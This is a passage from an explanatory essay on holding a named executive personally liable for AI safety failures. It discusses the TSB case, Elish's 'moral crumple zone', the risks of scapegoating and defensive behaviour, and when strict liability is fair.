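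The TSB case also supports the objection that companies and regulators will find a scapegoat. The bank's chief executive and board had also backed the move, but regulators fined no other individual. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. A company could create one by giving a safety manager a senior title but no power to delay a launch.

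Personal liability may also make people behave defensively. An executive afraid of punishment might collect 40 signatures before approving anything, which would recreate the problem of many hands. Subordinates might keep bad news from her so that she could later say she didn't know. Some good candidates would refuse the job.

These are good reasons to choose the person carefully, but not to leave the post empty. The chief executive is hard to scapegoat because she controls the budget and can stop the release. She should be able to defend herself by showing that she took reasonable steps, including trying to find out what her staff knew. Naming her shouldn't excuse anyone else, so in the invented case the safety chief would still have to explain the missing breach.

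Strict liability like Park's would be fair for duties that an executive can clearly meet or miss, such as getting the committee's approval before a launch or reporting an incident on time. It would be unfair to apply it to a judgment that a filter is good enough while experts still disagree about how to test filters.
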